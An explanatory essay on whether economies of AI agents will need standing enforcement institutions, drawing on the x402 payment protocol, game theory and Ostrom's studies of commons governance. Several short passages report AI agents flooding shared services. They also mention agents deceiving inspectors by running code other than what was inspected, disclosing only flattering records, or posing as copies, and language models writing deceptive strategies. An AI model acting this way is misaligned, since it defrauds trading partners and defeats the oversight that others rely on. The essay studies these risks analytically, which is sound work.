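# Will economies of AI agents need standing enforcement institutions?

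## What is being forecast, and what counts as a standing enforcement institution?

An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps and can act along the way, for example by sending messages or making payments. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. In Donnat's *Governing AI Economic Agency*, the principal sets the goal and the limits, and the agent does some or all of the perceiving, planning, deciding and executing. An agent economy is a setting in which many AI agents with different owners exchange goods, services, money or access to shared resources. It is an open question whether these agents can keep their agreements on their own or will need permanent bodies that judge breaches and impose penalties. The answer depends a good deal on what "need" and "permanent body" mean.

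Usage varies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a public register of agents, defines an agent as any system, including drones and robots, that uses AI to choose and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. *The Agent Economy* (2026) reserves the term "agent economy" for agents that own assets themselves and have identities independent of any human operator. This difference matters because an enforcer can usually act against an agent's owner as well as its software, but if the agent has no owner, the enforcer can act only against the software and whatever it holds.

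Even an agent with a principal can commit a breach that nobody planned. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, compare building an agent to writing a contract, because nobody can specify every contingency in advance, so the agent may optimise for something its designer never intended.

### One trade, and three ways to break it

x402 is an open protocol, developed mainly by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, that lets software pay for things on the web. Suppose a travel agency's agent needs tonight's hotel prices in Lisbon, and a data company sells them by the query through an agent of its own. Coinbase's *How x402 Works* gives the sequence. The buyer's agent sends an ordinary web request. The seller's server replies with the status code 402, "Payment Required", and a price, say a tenth of a cent. The buyer's agent signs a payment with its digital wallet and repeats the request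 with the signature attached. The seller checks the payment, either directly or through a facilitator, an outside service that verifies and settles payments. The server then prepares the answer, the facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain (a shared public ledger), and after the ledger confirms it the server sends the prices.

The buyer therefore pays before the data arrives, so the seller can take the payment and send nothing. Coinbase's *FAQ* describes payments under the two basic pricing schemes as irreversible. The buyer gets a refund only if the seller sends the money back. The *FAQ* mentions escrow, which would hold the money until someone or something confirms delivery, only as a possible future addition. The facilitator doesn't help, because it checks the payment and not the prices.

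False description is harder to catch. If the seller sends last month's prices labelled as tonight's, the file looks right, and the travel agency finds out only when customers complain, if at all.

Overuse of a shared service hurts people outside the deal. The data company may collect its prices by querying hotels' booking sites thousands of times a minute, at almost no cost to itself, until the sites slow down for everyone. Something similar has already led to a public complaint. According to TechSpot's *Wikipedia says rogue AI agents from OpenAI edited its private wikis*, the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, accuses OpenAI's agents of flooding its servers with requests. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) looks at the same pressure on public offices, where agents could make a service easier to use and the extra demand could strain it.

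### The games behind the breaches

Game theorists call such situations social dilemmas. Each party gains by defecting (breaking the deal or taking more than its share), but all are worse off if all defect. Three simple games capture most of what matters about these dilemmas.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does (5 against 3, or 1 against 0), so two self-interested players who meet once get 1 each instead of 3. The hotel trade is a one-sided version. The buyer pays first, so only the seller is then tempted to defect. A buyer who foresees this will not pay, and both lose the trade.

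The public-goods game extends the problem to a group. Each of *n* players has some money and decides how much to put in a common pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by a factor *r*, larger than 1 but smaller than *n*, and divides it equally among the players. Each unit contributed brings the group *r* units but returns only *r/n*, less than one unit, to the contributor. With four players, 10 units each and *r* = 1.6, everyone ends with 16 if all contribute everything and with 10 if nobody contributes. If one player contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything, the free-rider ends with 22 and the others with 12. A shared list of dishonest sellers has this structure, since each report takes the reporter some effort and protects everybody. Punishment has the same structure, which is one reason to wonder whether any trader will take it on.

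A common-pool resource, such as a fishery or a website open to all, is hard to keep users out of, and one user's share leaves less for others. Suppose one more request to the website is worth *b* to the sender and causes delays that do a total harm of *c*, spread evenly over *N* users. The sender bears only *c/N*, so sending the request benefits the sender whenever *b* exceeds *c/N*, even if *b* is far below *c* and the group loses. The resulting overuse is the counterpart of giving too little in a public-goods game. Recovery varies by resource, since a website recovers as soon as traffic drops while a fishery may never recover.

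### What an enforcer does

Enforcement involves three tasks: detecting a breach, judging it and penalising it. In the case of the false hotel prices, someone has to compare the file with what the hotels charged. Someone then has to decide whether the gap was due to fraud, an out-of-date copy or the buyer's misreading of the terms. The penalty could be making the seller pay, lowering its reputation or excluding it. Different parties can do these tasks, but enforcement is weak if any of them is left undone.

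Each of them is difficult at present. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) observes that the designers of x402 did not build it to establish who is responsible for a payment, and that public registries of agents rest on voluntary, unverified claims of ownership. Blycha and colleagues argue that no infrastructure yet attributes and enforces liability between organisations at the speed at which agents act, and that courts settle liability slowly and after the event. Both sources are promoting a remedy, which is a reason to discount their claims somewhat, but Hodge draws on payment records and Blycha and colleagues on law. Donnat lists combining detection, judgement and sanction into one working system as an unsolved problem, and adds that agents may misrepresent their own set-up to whoever inspects them.

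A standing enforcement institution is a body or system that passes three tests. It is permanent, meaning that it keeps running between disputes and traders can count on it before they make a deal. It is not a party to the deal and has no stake in it. And it can sanction, meaning that it can impose a penalty the offender cannot simply refuse.

| | Permanent | No stake in the deal | Can sanction | Standing enforcement institution |
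|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's own refund desk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Buyer who stops dealing with a cheat | No | No | Yes | No |
| Mediator hired for one dispute | No | Yes | No | No |
| x402 facilitator | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Marketplace that can freeze traders' accounts | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Court | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"Mostly" is hard to apply to marketplaces. A marketplace earns a fee on each sale, so it has an interest in keeping big sellers happy, though it usually has no stake in who wins a particular dispute. When it sells its own goods, it becomes a party to those sales and fails the test for them.

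Reputation records are the other case that is hard to classify. Hadfield and Koh explain that a record of past behaviour can sustain cooperation because later trading partners can see a breach and punish it. But a record alone does not count as a standing enforcement institution, because each partner judges and punishes breaches for itself. A bureau that investigates complaints and removes offenders from a list that traders depend on does count.

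### Sandbox economies and the default path

Where an enforcer might come from depends on how the agent economy comes about. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper written largely at Google DeepMind, sorts agent economies along two dimensions. The first is whether the economy is intentional, built for a purpose such as safe experimentation, or emergent, a by-product of many people adopting agents. The second is whether its boundary with the human economy is permeable, letting money, goods and shocks pass through, or impermeable, keeping them out. A laboratory's closed test market with its own play currency is intentional and impermeable. The paper uses the term "sandbox economy" for any set of linked agent markets, but concedes that a completely sealed one would be useless.

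In one of their scenarios, two personal assistants, A and B, want the same holiday accommodation on the same date and negotiate through a third agent, C. They agree that A will give way and B will pay A for the concession. If B books first and then doesn't pay, A's user has given up the room for nothing.

Tomašev and colleagues' central forecast is that, unless something changes, a vast and probably permeable agent economy will emerge by accident. They treat this as a starting assumption, supported by the spread of agents and of common protocols for connecting them. Later evidence supports "permeable" better than "vast". Hodge found that 99.6% of the value settled through known x402 facilitators was in USDC, a token pegged to the US dollar, so agents on this system are spending much the same money as everyone else.

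The amount that agents spend is uncertain. Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports that the analysis firm Chainalysis counted more than 138 million payments on Base, a single blockchain. Hodge counted 198.9 million settlements on three blockchains since May 2025, worth about $52.7 million, or some 26 cents each. After Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, $25.62 million remained. Only 0.6% to 7.5% of that, or between about $150,000 and $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. Hodge assumed that agents vary what they buy, and accepts that the range may miss agents that pay one service repeatedly. Large counts are weak evidence of agent activity because a simple script leaves the same trace as an agent. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) adds that an x402 payment looks identical on the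 ledger to other authorised transfers of the same type. Agents may also be spending through other channels that are harder to observe from outside.

Tomašev and colleagues note that a fully permeable, emergent agent economy, the default path, would amount to AI agents taking part in the existing human economy. Courts, card networks and marketplaces already operate there, so on that path the forecast is largely about whether they can cover trades between agents, and less about whether agents will create new institutions.

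Donnat objects that a single measure of permeability leaves out too much, and splits the boundary into six "gates" that can be open or shut separately: legal recognition, finance, digital services, physical infrastructure, scarce inputs such as computing power, and the labour market. The objection is a good one here. If the financial gate were open and the legal one shut, money would flow freely under agreements that were not legally binding, and an overall score of "fairly permeable" would not show this problem.

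### Four possible outcomes

**No standing enforcer.** Agents either absorb the losses from broken deals or rely on reputation, code or self-enforcing agreements, which each party keeps because breaking them would leave it worse off. An x402 purchase, taken by itself, works this way. *The Agent Economy* presents a version of this arrangement as a goal, with verifiable records of past performance replacing central intermediaries.

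**A standing enforcer run by the agents themselves.** *AgentCity* (2026) proposes that agents put up a stake when they register, which makes it expensive to create many false identities. A panel would weigh the evidence and could freeze operations or order sanctions. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes an adjudication layer that confiscates collateral, cuts reputation and can permanently bar an owner from deploying new agents. Such a body belongs in this category only if the agents control it. If outside humans staff the panel and have the final say, it is an external enforcer, even if it uses the agents' software.

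**A private external enforcer** is a platform, payment network or arbitration body. Hadfield and Koh point out that private organisations did much of the enforcement among human merchants before the regulatory state existed, by keeping records and forming clubs that could exclude people.

**Public external enforcers** include courts and regulators. Tomašev and colleagues want regulators to be able to revoke an agent's credentials, and mention laws that would forbid dealing with unregistered agents. They also want three tiers of oversight, in which automated monitors flag suspicious activity, automated adjudicators place temporary holds, and human experts take the hardest cases.

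Real economies will mix these, so we have to classify them by who actually judges and penalises most breaches. A court may have jurisdiction over a sale worth a tenth of a cent, but nobody will sue over it. The court might still deter a seller from cheating a million buyers, if a regulator or a group of claimants could combine the cases.

### Needed, built, and how bad the alternative is

Predicting that enforcement institutions will be needed is different from predicting that they will be built, and either prediction can come true without the other. Tomašev and colleagues argue that the permeability of an agent economy results from many people's choices and no single actor controls it, so changing it requires first solving a collective-action problem. Enforcement faces the same problem wherever each firm would rather let another pay for it, so a needed institution might never appear. A marketplace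 may also set up a dispute service to attract customers or comply with a law, even if the economy would have managed without one. Counting institutions is therefore not enough to settle a forecast that they will be needed.

"Need" also has a strong and a weak sense. In the strong sense, trade shrinks to almost nothing without an enforcer, or the shared resource runs out. In the weak sense, trade continues with worse results: fewer deals, smaller ones, higher prices to cover losses, and a preference for partners already known. Hadfield and Koh write that "well-functioning markets" exist only where a host of legal rules exists. This supports a need in the weak sense, but it doesn't settle whether there is one in the strong sense, since smuggling and illegal drug markets function to some degree with no court to turn to.

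As the stakes rise, an economy's need for enforcement probably shifts from the weak sense towards the strong one. A buyer cheated out of 26 cents can try another seller, and a market in such purchases could survive a fair amount of fraud. Few firms would place a $50,000 order on the same terms, paying first and leaving refunds to the seller's discretion. In experiments, agents earning a fifth less without sanctions is evidence of weak need, while evidence of strong need requires something like agents fishing a fishery until no fish are left.

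## When do self-interested agents keep agreements without an enforcer?

A self-interested agent keeps an agreement without an enforcer when it would lose more in future trade by cheating than it would gain today. Game theorists worked out the conditions with people and firms in mind, but the same conditions apply to software agents if we treat the payoffs as belonging to their principals. The principal keeps the money, and can reprogram or replace an agent that loses business.

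### Trading with the same partner

Suppose two agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each round, an agent earns *T* if it defects while its partner cooperates, *R* if both cooperate, *P* if both defect, and *S* if it cooperates while its partner defects, with *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit earned next round. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be a next round. If a buyer has an 80% chance of coming back, the seller's δ cannot exceed 0.8, however patient the seller is.

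Let both agents cooperate until one defects, after which both defect forever. An agent that keeps the agreement earns *R* every round, which is worth *R*/(1−δ) in total. An agent that cheats earns *T* once and *P* ever after, which is worth *T* + δ*P*/(1−δ). Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

*R*/(1−δ) ≥ *T* + δ*P*/(1−δ), or, rearranged, δ ≥ (*T*−*R*)/(*T*−*P*).

With *T* = 3, *R* = 2 and *P* = 1, the threshold for δ is 0.5. At δ = 0.6, honesty is worth 5 and cheating 4.5, but at δ = 0.4, honesty is worth about 3.3 and cheating about 3.7. The condition is equivalent to δ(*R*−*P*)/(1−δ) ≥ *T*−*R*, where the left side is the value of the trade lost later and the right side is the immediate gain from cheating.

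This is a simple case of the folk theorem. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (2025) gives a version in which two players can sustain any pair of actions that leaves each better off than the worst the other can force on it, provided δ is high enough. The theorem covers so many outcomes that it predicts little. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and so are many lopsided deals, so a high δ allows an agreement to hold but does not guarantee that it will. People do respond to δ, though. In Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, laboratory subjects played prisoner's dilemmas that continued at random, and the prospect of further rounds reduced opportunism by about as much as theory predicts.

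### Missed breaches and new names

So far the victim has always noticed the breach. The travel agency that bought last month's hotel prices might not. If the victim notices with probability *q*, the cheat's expected loss shrinks in proportion and the condition becomes

*q*δ(*R*−*P*)/(1−δ) ≥ *T*−*R*.

With the same payoffs, δ must be at least 0.8 if the victim notices one breach in four (*q* = 0.25), and above 0.95 if the victim notices one in twenty.

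Late detection also helps the cheat. If a seller can complete *L* fraudulent trades before the buyer discovers the first, honesty pays only if δ^*L* ≥ (*T*−*R*)/(*T*−*P*). For *L* = 100, δ must be at least 0.993. Faster trading raises δ, because a principal hardly discounts a payment due in the next second. But if frauds come to light only when customers complain a week later, faster trading also raises *L*. When δ reflects impatience alone, the two effects cancel exactly, and the condition depends on how much the principal discounts a week's wait. A firm that means to trade for years barely discounts it, so it should meet the condition, but a seller that can vanish within the week may not.

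Vanishing is easy if names are cheap. Suppose a cheat can return under a new name at a cost *k*, which might be a registration fee or a lost deposit. Getting caught then costs *k* instead of the future trade, and the condition becomes

*q*δ*k* ≥ *T*−*R*.

With δ = 0.9 and *q* = 0.25, *k* must be about 4.4, more than two rounds of honest earnings. If the same seller couldn't change its name, it would stay honest, because cheating would lose it trade worth 10. If new names are free, the left side is zero, however patient the seller is. A seller can also run many false or disposable names at once, known as Sybil identities, and use some to vouch for others.

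A community can raise *k* without charging a fee by treating newcomers badly. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a convention in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players. In the example above, if newcomers earn 1 a round instead of 2, it takes six rounds to raise the loss from taking a new name above 4.4. Honest newcomers bear this loss too. The paper proves that no equilibrium does significantly better than this convention, given a large population matched at random, finite lives, freely changeable names and a small but persistent rate of mistakes.

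The ways around this result have drawbacks. Friedman and Resnick acknowledge that an entry fee lets players trust newcomers but shuts out those who expect to earn little. They also describe how to use standard encryption to issue free names that nobody can replace, but somebody still has to make sure that no trader collects two. For agents, that means tying each name to a principal, which existing public registries do not reliably do.

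### Enforcement among strangers

Agents will often trade with partners they never meet again, so a victim of cheating can't punish the cheater by refusing later trades. Other traders have to do the punishing, an arrangement called community enforcement. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that this can work even if each trader knows only its own experience. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, a set of Northwestern University course slides, describes the strategy. Players are paired at random each round without learning whom they face. Each player cooperates until a partner defects, then defects against everyone from then on. Defection therefore spreads through the population until it reaches the player who started it, so a patient player will not defect first.

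The threat of contagion is weakest with the first victim, who may prefer not to retaliate. The victim believes that at most one other player is defecting, and by continuing to cooperate it can slow the spread of defection and benefit from others' cooperation a little longer. Kandori avoids this problem by assuming that a player who cooperates with a defector loses a great deal, which gives the victim a reason to defect in self-defence. Pei objects that the required loss becomes implausibly large as the population grows, and that a single defection, even an accidental one, ends cooperation for everyone.

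Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved much of this with amnesties. After each round, a public random draw decides whether all players forget the past and cooperate again. The chance of an amnesty limits the damage that retaliation does, so a victim has less to lose by retaliating. For any population size and any prisoner's-dilemma payoffs, if players are patient enough, some rate of amnesty leaves the punishment harsh enough to deter cheats and mild enough for victims to carry out. Ellison then showed that patient players can sustain cooperation without the public draw, and that the arrangement tolerates a small rate of accidental defection. Players who always defect are harder to deal with. A market open to any agent will probably contain some, and Pei notes that a player who suspects there are many may see no point in cooperating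 after an amnesty.

Purchases like the hotel-data trade cause a further problem because only the seller can cheat. A cheated buyer still expects the next seller to be honest, so refusing to buy would only deprive it of a good deal. In Pei's example, the buyer earns 1 from an honest sale and 0 from staying away, so it keeps buying and the boycott never starts. Deb and González-Díaz, whose work Pei summarises, found a solution for large and very patient communities. Buyers delay their boycott until they expect cheating to be widespread, when they lose little by staying away. The scheme depends on everyone following the same long timetable from the start, which is a lot to expect of agents that join and leave at will.

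Cooperation is much easier to sustain when agents' past conduct is recorded. Kandori also proved that a community can reach any mutually beneficial outcome if each member carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes systematically with conduct. Heller and Mohlin (2020), in *Observations on Cooperation*, found that seeing how a partner behaved in only two earlier interactions is enough to sustain cooperation. But *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (2024) shows that players who choose which evidence of their past to disclose almost always defect if they live long enough. An agent that chooses which parts of its history to disclose is therefore much less trustworthy than one whose whole history is public.

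Even complete records leave the problem of honest failure. Data can arrive late because a network went down. Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024), in *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, let every player see a partner's full history of successful and failed deals, but not the reasons for the failures. Scale the payoffs so that mutual defection gives 0 and mutual cooperation gives 1, and let *g* be the extra gain from cheating a cooperator. If an honest deal succeeds with probability *p*, cooperation is possible only if

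*p* ≥ 4*g*/(1+*g*)².

The result leaves out equilibria in which two partners defect although both would do better by cooperating. With payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, *g* is 1 and the right-hand side equals 1, so any honest failure rules out cooperation. When the temptation *g* is smaller, cooperation can survive some honest failures. If 5% of honest deals fail, Fudenberg and Wolitzky's formula for the best possible outcome gives about 99% of the potential gains when *g* is 0.1, and about 88% when *g* is 0.5.

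As failures or temptations to cheat grow, cooperation declines faster in a community than in a fixed partnership, because community punishment spreads to innocent players. Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that community enforcement is comparatively good at supporting low-stakes dealings. It therefore suits agents buying data for a fraction of a cent. A regular partner or an outside enforcer looks safer for a $50,000 order, where the temptation is likely to be larger relative to the profit on an honest deal.

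### Who pays to punish?

Kandori's reluctant victim faces a version of the second-order free-rider problem, which arises because punishment is itself a public good. A buyer that boycotts a cheap but dishonest seller pays more elsewhere, and most of the benefit goes to other buyers. People often punish anyway, and *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014) reviews experiments in which they did so at their own expense. A purchasing agent has no such inclination unless its training or instructions give it one, and only experiments on AI models can show how often that happens.

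A standard theoretical solution is to punish anyone who fails to punish a cheater, then anyone who fails to punish that agent, and so on. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, reject it because only the strategy itself gives anyone a reason to follow it. It also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as cheating, whereas their own model starts without that agreement.

Two buyers purchase from one seller every round and pay in advance, and no court exists. Say the price is 10, honest delivery costs the seller 5.5, and δ is 0.9. Cheating one buyer saves the seller 5.5. If only the victim boycotts for one round, the seller loses a profit of 4.5 next round, worth 4.05 today, and cheating pays. If both buyers boycott, the loss is 8.1 and cheating does not pay. In general, with a price *p* and a delivery cost *c*, a boycott works only if both buyers join when

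δ*p*/(1+δ) < *c* < 2δ*p*/(1+2δ),

which here means a cost between about 4.7 and 6.4.

The buyer that suffered no harm joins the boycott to preserve the threat of future ones. If it stays out, the victim concludes that this buyer no longer finds joint boycotts worthwhile and gives up on them too. The seller is then free to cheat either buyer. A buyer will give up a round of trade to prevent this if it is patient enough and the risk of being cheated is high enough.

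The buyers must also recognise the same breach. Each judges a delivery by its own circumstances, which the other cannot see, so a delay that ruins one may not bother the other. Hadfield and Weingast therefore add a third party that publicly classifies conduct as wrongful or not but punishes nobody. Their examples include village elders, a merchants' guild and the United States Supreme Court. The third party's rules must be stable and open to all, and they must cover enough of each buyer's grievances that the buyer finds it worthwhile to support them by boycotting. Buyers can then deter the seller on their own, because each can tell the other's boycott from a private quarrel.

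This model of punishment without an enforcer still relies on something close to a standing judge, because the body that classifies conduct may well be permanent and neutral. If it only classifies conduct, it is not a standing enforcement institution, because it cannot punish. For agents, it might be a published standard for what counts as fresh hotel data and a service that applies the standard to disputed files.

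The model's reach is limited because it assumes that every buyer sees every delivery and that the boycott fails unless both buyers join. In a market with thousands of buyers, no single one is indispensable, so each can again leave the boycott to the rest. Hadfield and Weingast also accept that the rules may protect only the elite if a boycott needs no one else's support. Rules settled on by a few large buyers could therefore leave the agents of small firms unprotected.

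### Reading code, binding promises and acting alike

Software agents could cooperate even in a single encounter, with no future dealings to lose, because they can read each other's code, which human traders cannot do. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) considers players who each submit a program to a shared computer, where every program can read the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a one-line program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate and get *R*. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who deviated gets at most *P*, which is less than *R*. Tennenholtz extended the idea to games with any number of players and showed that it supports every set of payoffs that players can reach by acting independently, provided each gets at least what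 it could secure by itself.

Exact matching is brittle because one extra space in the code turns cooperation into defection. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász et al., 2014) describes a program that instead cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate even though each one's choice depends on the other's, because Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, lets both find the proof.

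Agents can also use simulation to sustain cooperation. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) analyses a design in which a program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and cooperates only if the simulated opponent does. The simulated opponent may run a simulation in turn, but the chain ends after about 1/ε steps on average, or 20 if ε is 0.05. With three players, each simulation has to simulate two others, so the number of simulations grows exponentially.

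These results assume that each program sees exactly the code that will run against it. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call this a strong assumption, because an outsider can often only send queries to a deployed model, or may know only which company built it. In their experiments with partial information, more transparency led to more cooperation. An AI agent's behaviour also depends on its prompt, its tools and billions of numerical weights, which no opponent can check line by line. Language models might be able to read each other's code approximately, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, observed both cooperative and deceptive strategies when language models wrote the programs.

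The most basic failure is that an agent, such as a seller, can pass inspection with an honest program and then run a different one. Tennenholtz's shared computer rules this out, but someone has to operate that computer, and both sides have to trust it. A blockchain is one candidate for such a computer.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) generalises from programs to any device that binds a player in advance and responds to the other player's device. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who always fights, or a flexible one, who cooperates with another flexible lawyer and fights everyone else. Hiring a flexible lawyer is never worse than the alternatives, and if both spouses do it, the divorce is amicable. The paper proves that with a rich enough set of devices, two players can reach any feasible outcome that gives each at least what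 it could guarantee itself. Neither has to commit, since each can choose to play the original game instead. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* extends the idea to players with private information, who can commit to disclose it conditionally. It shows that in some cases conditional disclosure achieves efficient deals that unconditional disclosure cannot.

Careless commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other by $50, no pair of prices keeps both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by having each commitment device respond to the rival's device rather than to the price it produces. In their example of newspaper advertisements, the newspaper or a legal authority has to check that the advertisements are consistent with each other. Conditional commitments can also hurt outsiders. Kalai and colleagues cite research showing that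 one such commitment, a promise to match any competitor's price, can lead every seller to charge the monopoly price.

Kalai and colleagues leave open what makes a commitment binding, including whether the players can create commitment devices themselves or need an outside party to supply them. They cite one argument that unobserved delegation cannot really change the outcome and another that it sometimes can. Their most familiar example of a conditional commitment is the legal contract, which is binding because courts enforce it. An agent's promise is binding only if its principal cannot quietly override it, so an agreement that seems to have no enforcer may still depend on one.

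Copies of one model might also cooperate because they expect to choose alike. If two agents run the same model on the same instructions, they will probably either both cooperate or both defect. Mutual cooperation is better for each of them, so an agent that reasons this way cooperates. Philosophers dispute the reasoning, since one agent's choice doesn't cause the other's. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) connects the question to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to act on such correlations, and builds on the idea that it sometimes makes sense to cooperate with a similar opponent. In trade, the agents are usually only partly similar. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent may share a model, but they have different instructions and face different choices. Once the buyer has paid, only the seller can gain by defecting. An agent can also pretend to be a copy, in which case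 the two may not choose alike.

### How the traits of agents change the conditions

Copying agents can also make cheating easier to detect. Monderer and Tennenholtz's *Distributed Games* studies players who each run several agents in parallel games. The agents broadcast messages that partly control what others can observe and remember, and this can make cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma an equilibrium. A travel firm's thousand purchasing agents could likewise share information after every purchase, so a seller that cheats one of them risks losing all their business.

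The threat of future consequences deters cheating less when models can be replaced. A principal can retire the model that cheated and carry on with a new one, and an update can make a good record a poor guide to future behaviour. Short-lived players can still be disciplined if their record follows them. In *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (2025), players deal only twice, and a one-bit record of the first deal follows them to the second. For AI agents, the record has to follow the principal, because the model may have been replaced by the next deal.

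| Trait | Makes cooperation easier | Makes cooperation harder | Likely balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Rounds come sooner, so δ is closer to 1 | More frauds fit in before anyone checks (higher *L*) | Little change unless checking speeds up too |
| Memory | Agents can log and share every deal, which raises *q* | Agents may disclose only the flattering entries | Easier if sellers cannot edit the records |
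| Copying | One principal's agents pool what they learn, which raises *q*; near-identical agents may choose alike | One flaw exposes every copy to the same fraud; copies can pose as independent referees | Easier among known copies, uncertain in open markets |
| Cheap identities | Honest newcomers can enter at little cost | A cheat can return for a small *k* | Harder |
| Replaceable models | A principal can remove a model that cheats | A principal can shed a bad record with the model, which lowers *k*; the code inspected may not be the code run | Harder unless records follow the principal |

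## What did Ostrom's research show about communities that govern themselves?

Farmers, herders and fishers have shared canals, pastures and fishing grounds for centuries under rules they made themselves. Their history is the best long-run evidence on whether the users of a common-pool resource can restrain one another. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared communities that succeeded with others that failed. Most of the successful communities in the book had guards, fines and judges, though readers often take it as evidence that groups can do without an enforcer.

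Ostrom argued against a view that Garrett Hardin made famous in 1968. Hardin imagined a pasture open to all, where herders keep adding animals until they ruin it. He called this the tragedy of the commons, and ten years later he saw private enterprise and socialism as the only alternatives to it. Other writers concluded that governments should take control of most natural resources.

Ostrom put the argument into a game with two herders. Each gets 10 if both limit their animals and 0 if neither does, while a lone defector gets 11 and the other herder loses 1. If the state fines every defector 2, limiting the herd becomes the better choice whatever the other herder does (10 against 9, or −1 against −2). But the state has to know who defected. Suppose it fines a guilty herder with probability *y* and an innocent one with probability *x*. Limiting the herd is then at least as good as overgrazing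 only if 2(*y* − *x*) ≥ 1. If the state fines 70% of the guilty and 30% of the innocent, 2(*y* − *x*) is only 0.8, and both herders overgraze as before.

Ostrom's alternative was for the herders to write their own contract and pay someone to enforce it. They know the pasture better than a distant official does, each can refuse a bad contract, and each has a reason to report the other's breaches. She warned that officials who see no government enforcer tend to assume that nobody is enforcing anything. Governments that nationalised village forests in countries such as Niger and Nepal abolished limits that villages had kept for generations. Some then hired too few foresters to enforce the new rules and paid them so little that bribes became common. In practice, the forests became open to all.

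### Eight principles at work

Successful communities had very different rules, so Ostrom looked for broader features they shared. She arrived at eight "design principles", which she called speculative and did not claim were necessary for success.

With **clear boundaries**, everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends. Törbel, a Swiss village of about 600 people, formed an association in 1483 to regulate its high pasture, forests and waste land. An outsider who bought land in the village gained no right to this shared land. Villages in Japan gave rights to households instead of individuals, and a household could not split in two without the village's permission. A large family therefore got no more than a small one.

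**The rules fit local conditions.** A 1517 rule in the Swiss village of Törbel forbids any citizen to send more cows to the summer pasture than he can feed over the winter. This ties each farmer's use of the commons to the size of his own farm. The rule is also easy to check because the village already counts the cows to share out the cheese. On the canals of Valencia in Spain, where water is scarcer and less predictable, farmers normally irrigate in a fixed order and each takes what he needs, but in a severe drought the crops that most need water come first.

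Most people who have to follow the rules can help change them. The farmers on each Valencia canal meet every two or three years to elect its chief officer, the syndic, who must own and farm land on that canal.

The people who watch for rule-breaking are users of the resource themselves or answer to those users. In Alanya, a Turkish port with about 100 fishers, competition for the best spots had led to violence by the early 1970s. Members of the local cooperative then worked out a rotation over more than ten years of trial and error. They listed the fishing sites and spaced them so that one net would not block the fish from the next. Every September the fishers draw lots for a starting site. Each boat moves one site east every day until January, then one site west every day until May. A fisher who is due at a good site will certainly turn up, and so will find any intruder without special effort.

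Where monitoring took more work, communities rewarded the monitors. Törbel let the official who enforced the winter-feed rule keep half of the fines. Several Japanese villages hired mounted guards, who could demand cash and sake from anyone they caught breaking the rules. Both arrangements gave someone a reason to punish rule-breakers, which reduces the second-order free-rider problem. Ostrom added that monitors also gain useful information. Most users will keep the rules as long as most others do, and a farmer who watches the canal learns whether the others are still keeping them.

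Under **graduated sanctions**, penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious breaches. Two surviving books of fines from Castellón, a Spanish irrigation community much like Valencia's, record 441 fines in 1443 and 499 in 1486. Most were for a few pennies, although the rules allowed far more. Ostrom estimated that some 1,000 irrigators each had about 25 chances a year to steal water, and the books show roughly 200 thefts, or 0.8% of the opportunities. If the guards missed three thefts out of four, the rate would still be only about 3%. Ostrom argued that a heavy fine would embitter a farmer who stole once to save a crop, while a small one would remind him that the guards will catch other thieves too. Japanese villages could banish the worst offenders.

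These communities were far more forgiving than the players in standard game theory, who respond to one defection by defecting forever. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in the Japanese village of Yamanaka took wood illegally. Witnesses kept quiet because they sympathised and expected the trouble to pass, and the commons survived.

Ostrom found that self-governing communities had quick, cheap ways to settle disputes. Valencia's water court, the Tribunal de las Aguas, has met for centuries on Thursday mornings outside the cathedral. The syndics of seven canals hear cases without lawyers and decide them on the spot. A syndic whose canal is involved takes no part in the decision.

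**Outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to organise.** Turkish law gave cooperatives a role in "local arrangements", and Alanya's fishers deposit their signed list of fishing sites with the mayor and the local police every year.

The last principle, nested layers, applies only to larger systems. Each Valencia canal runs its own affairs, but the seven syndics decide together when to apply the low-water rules.

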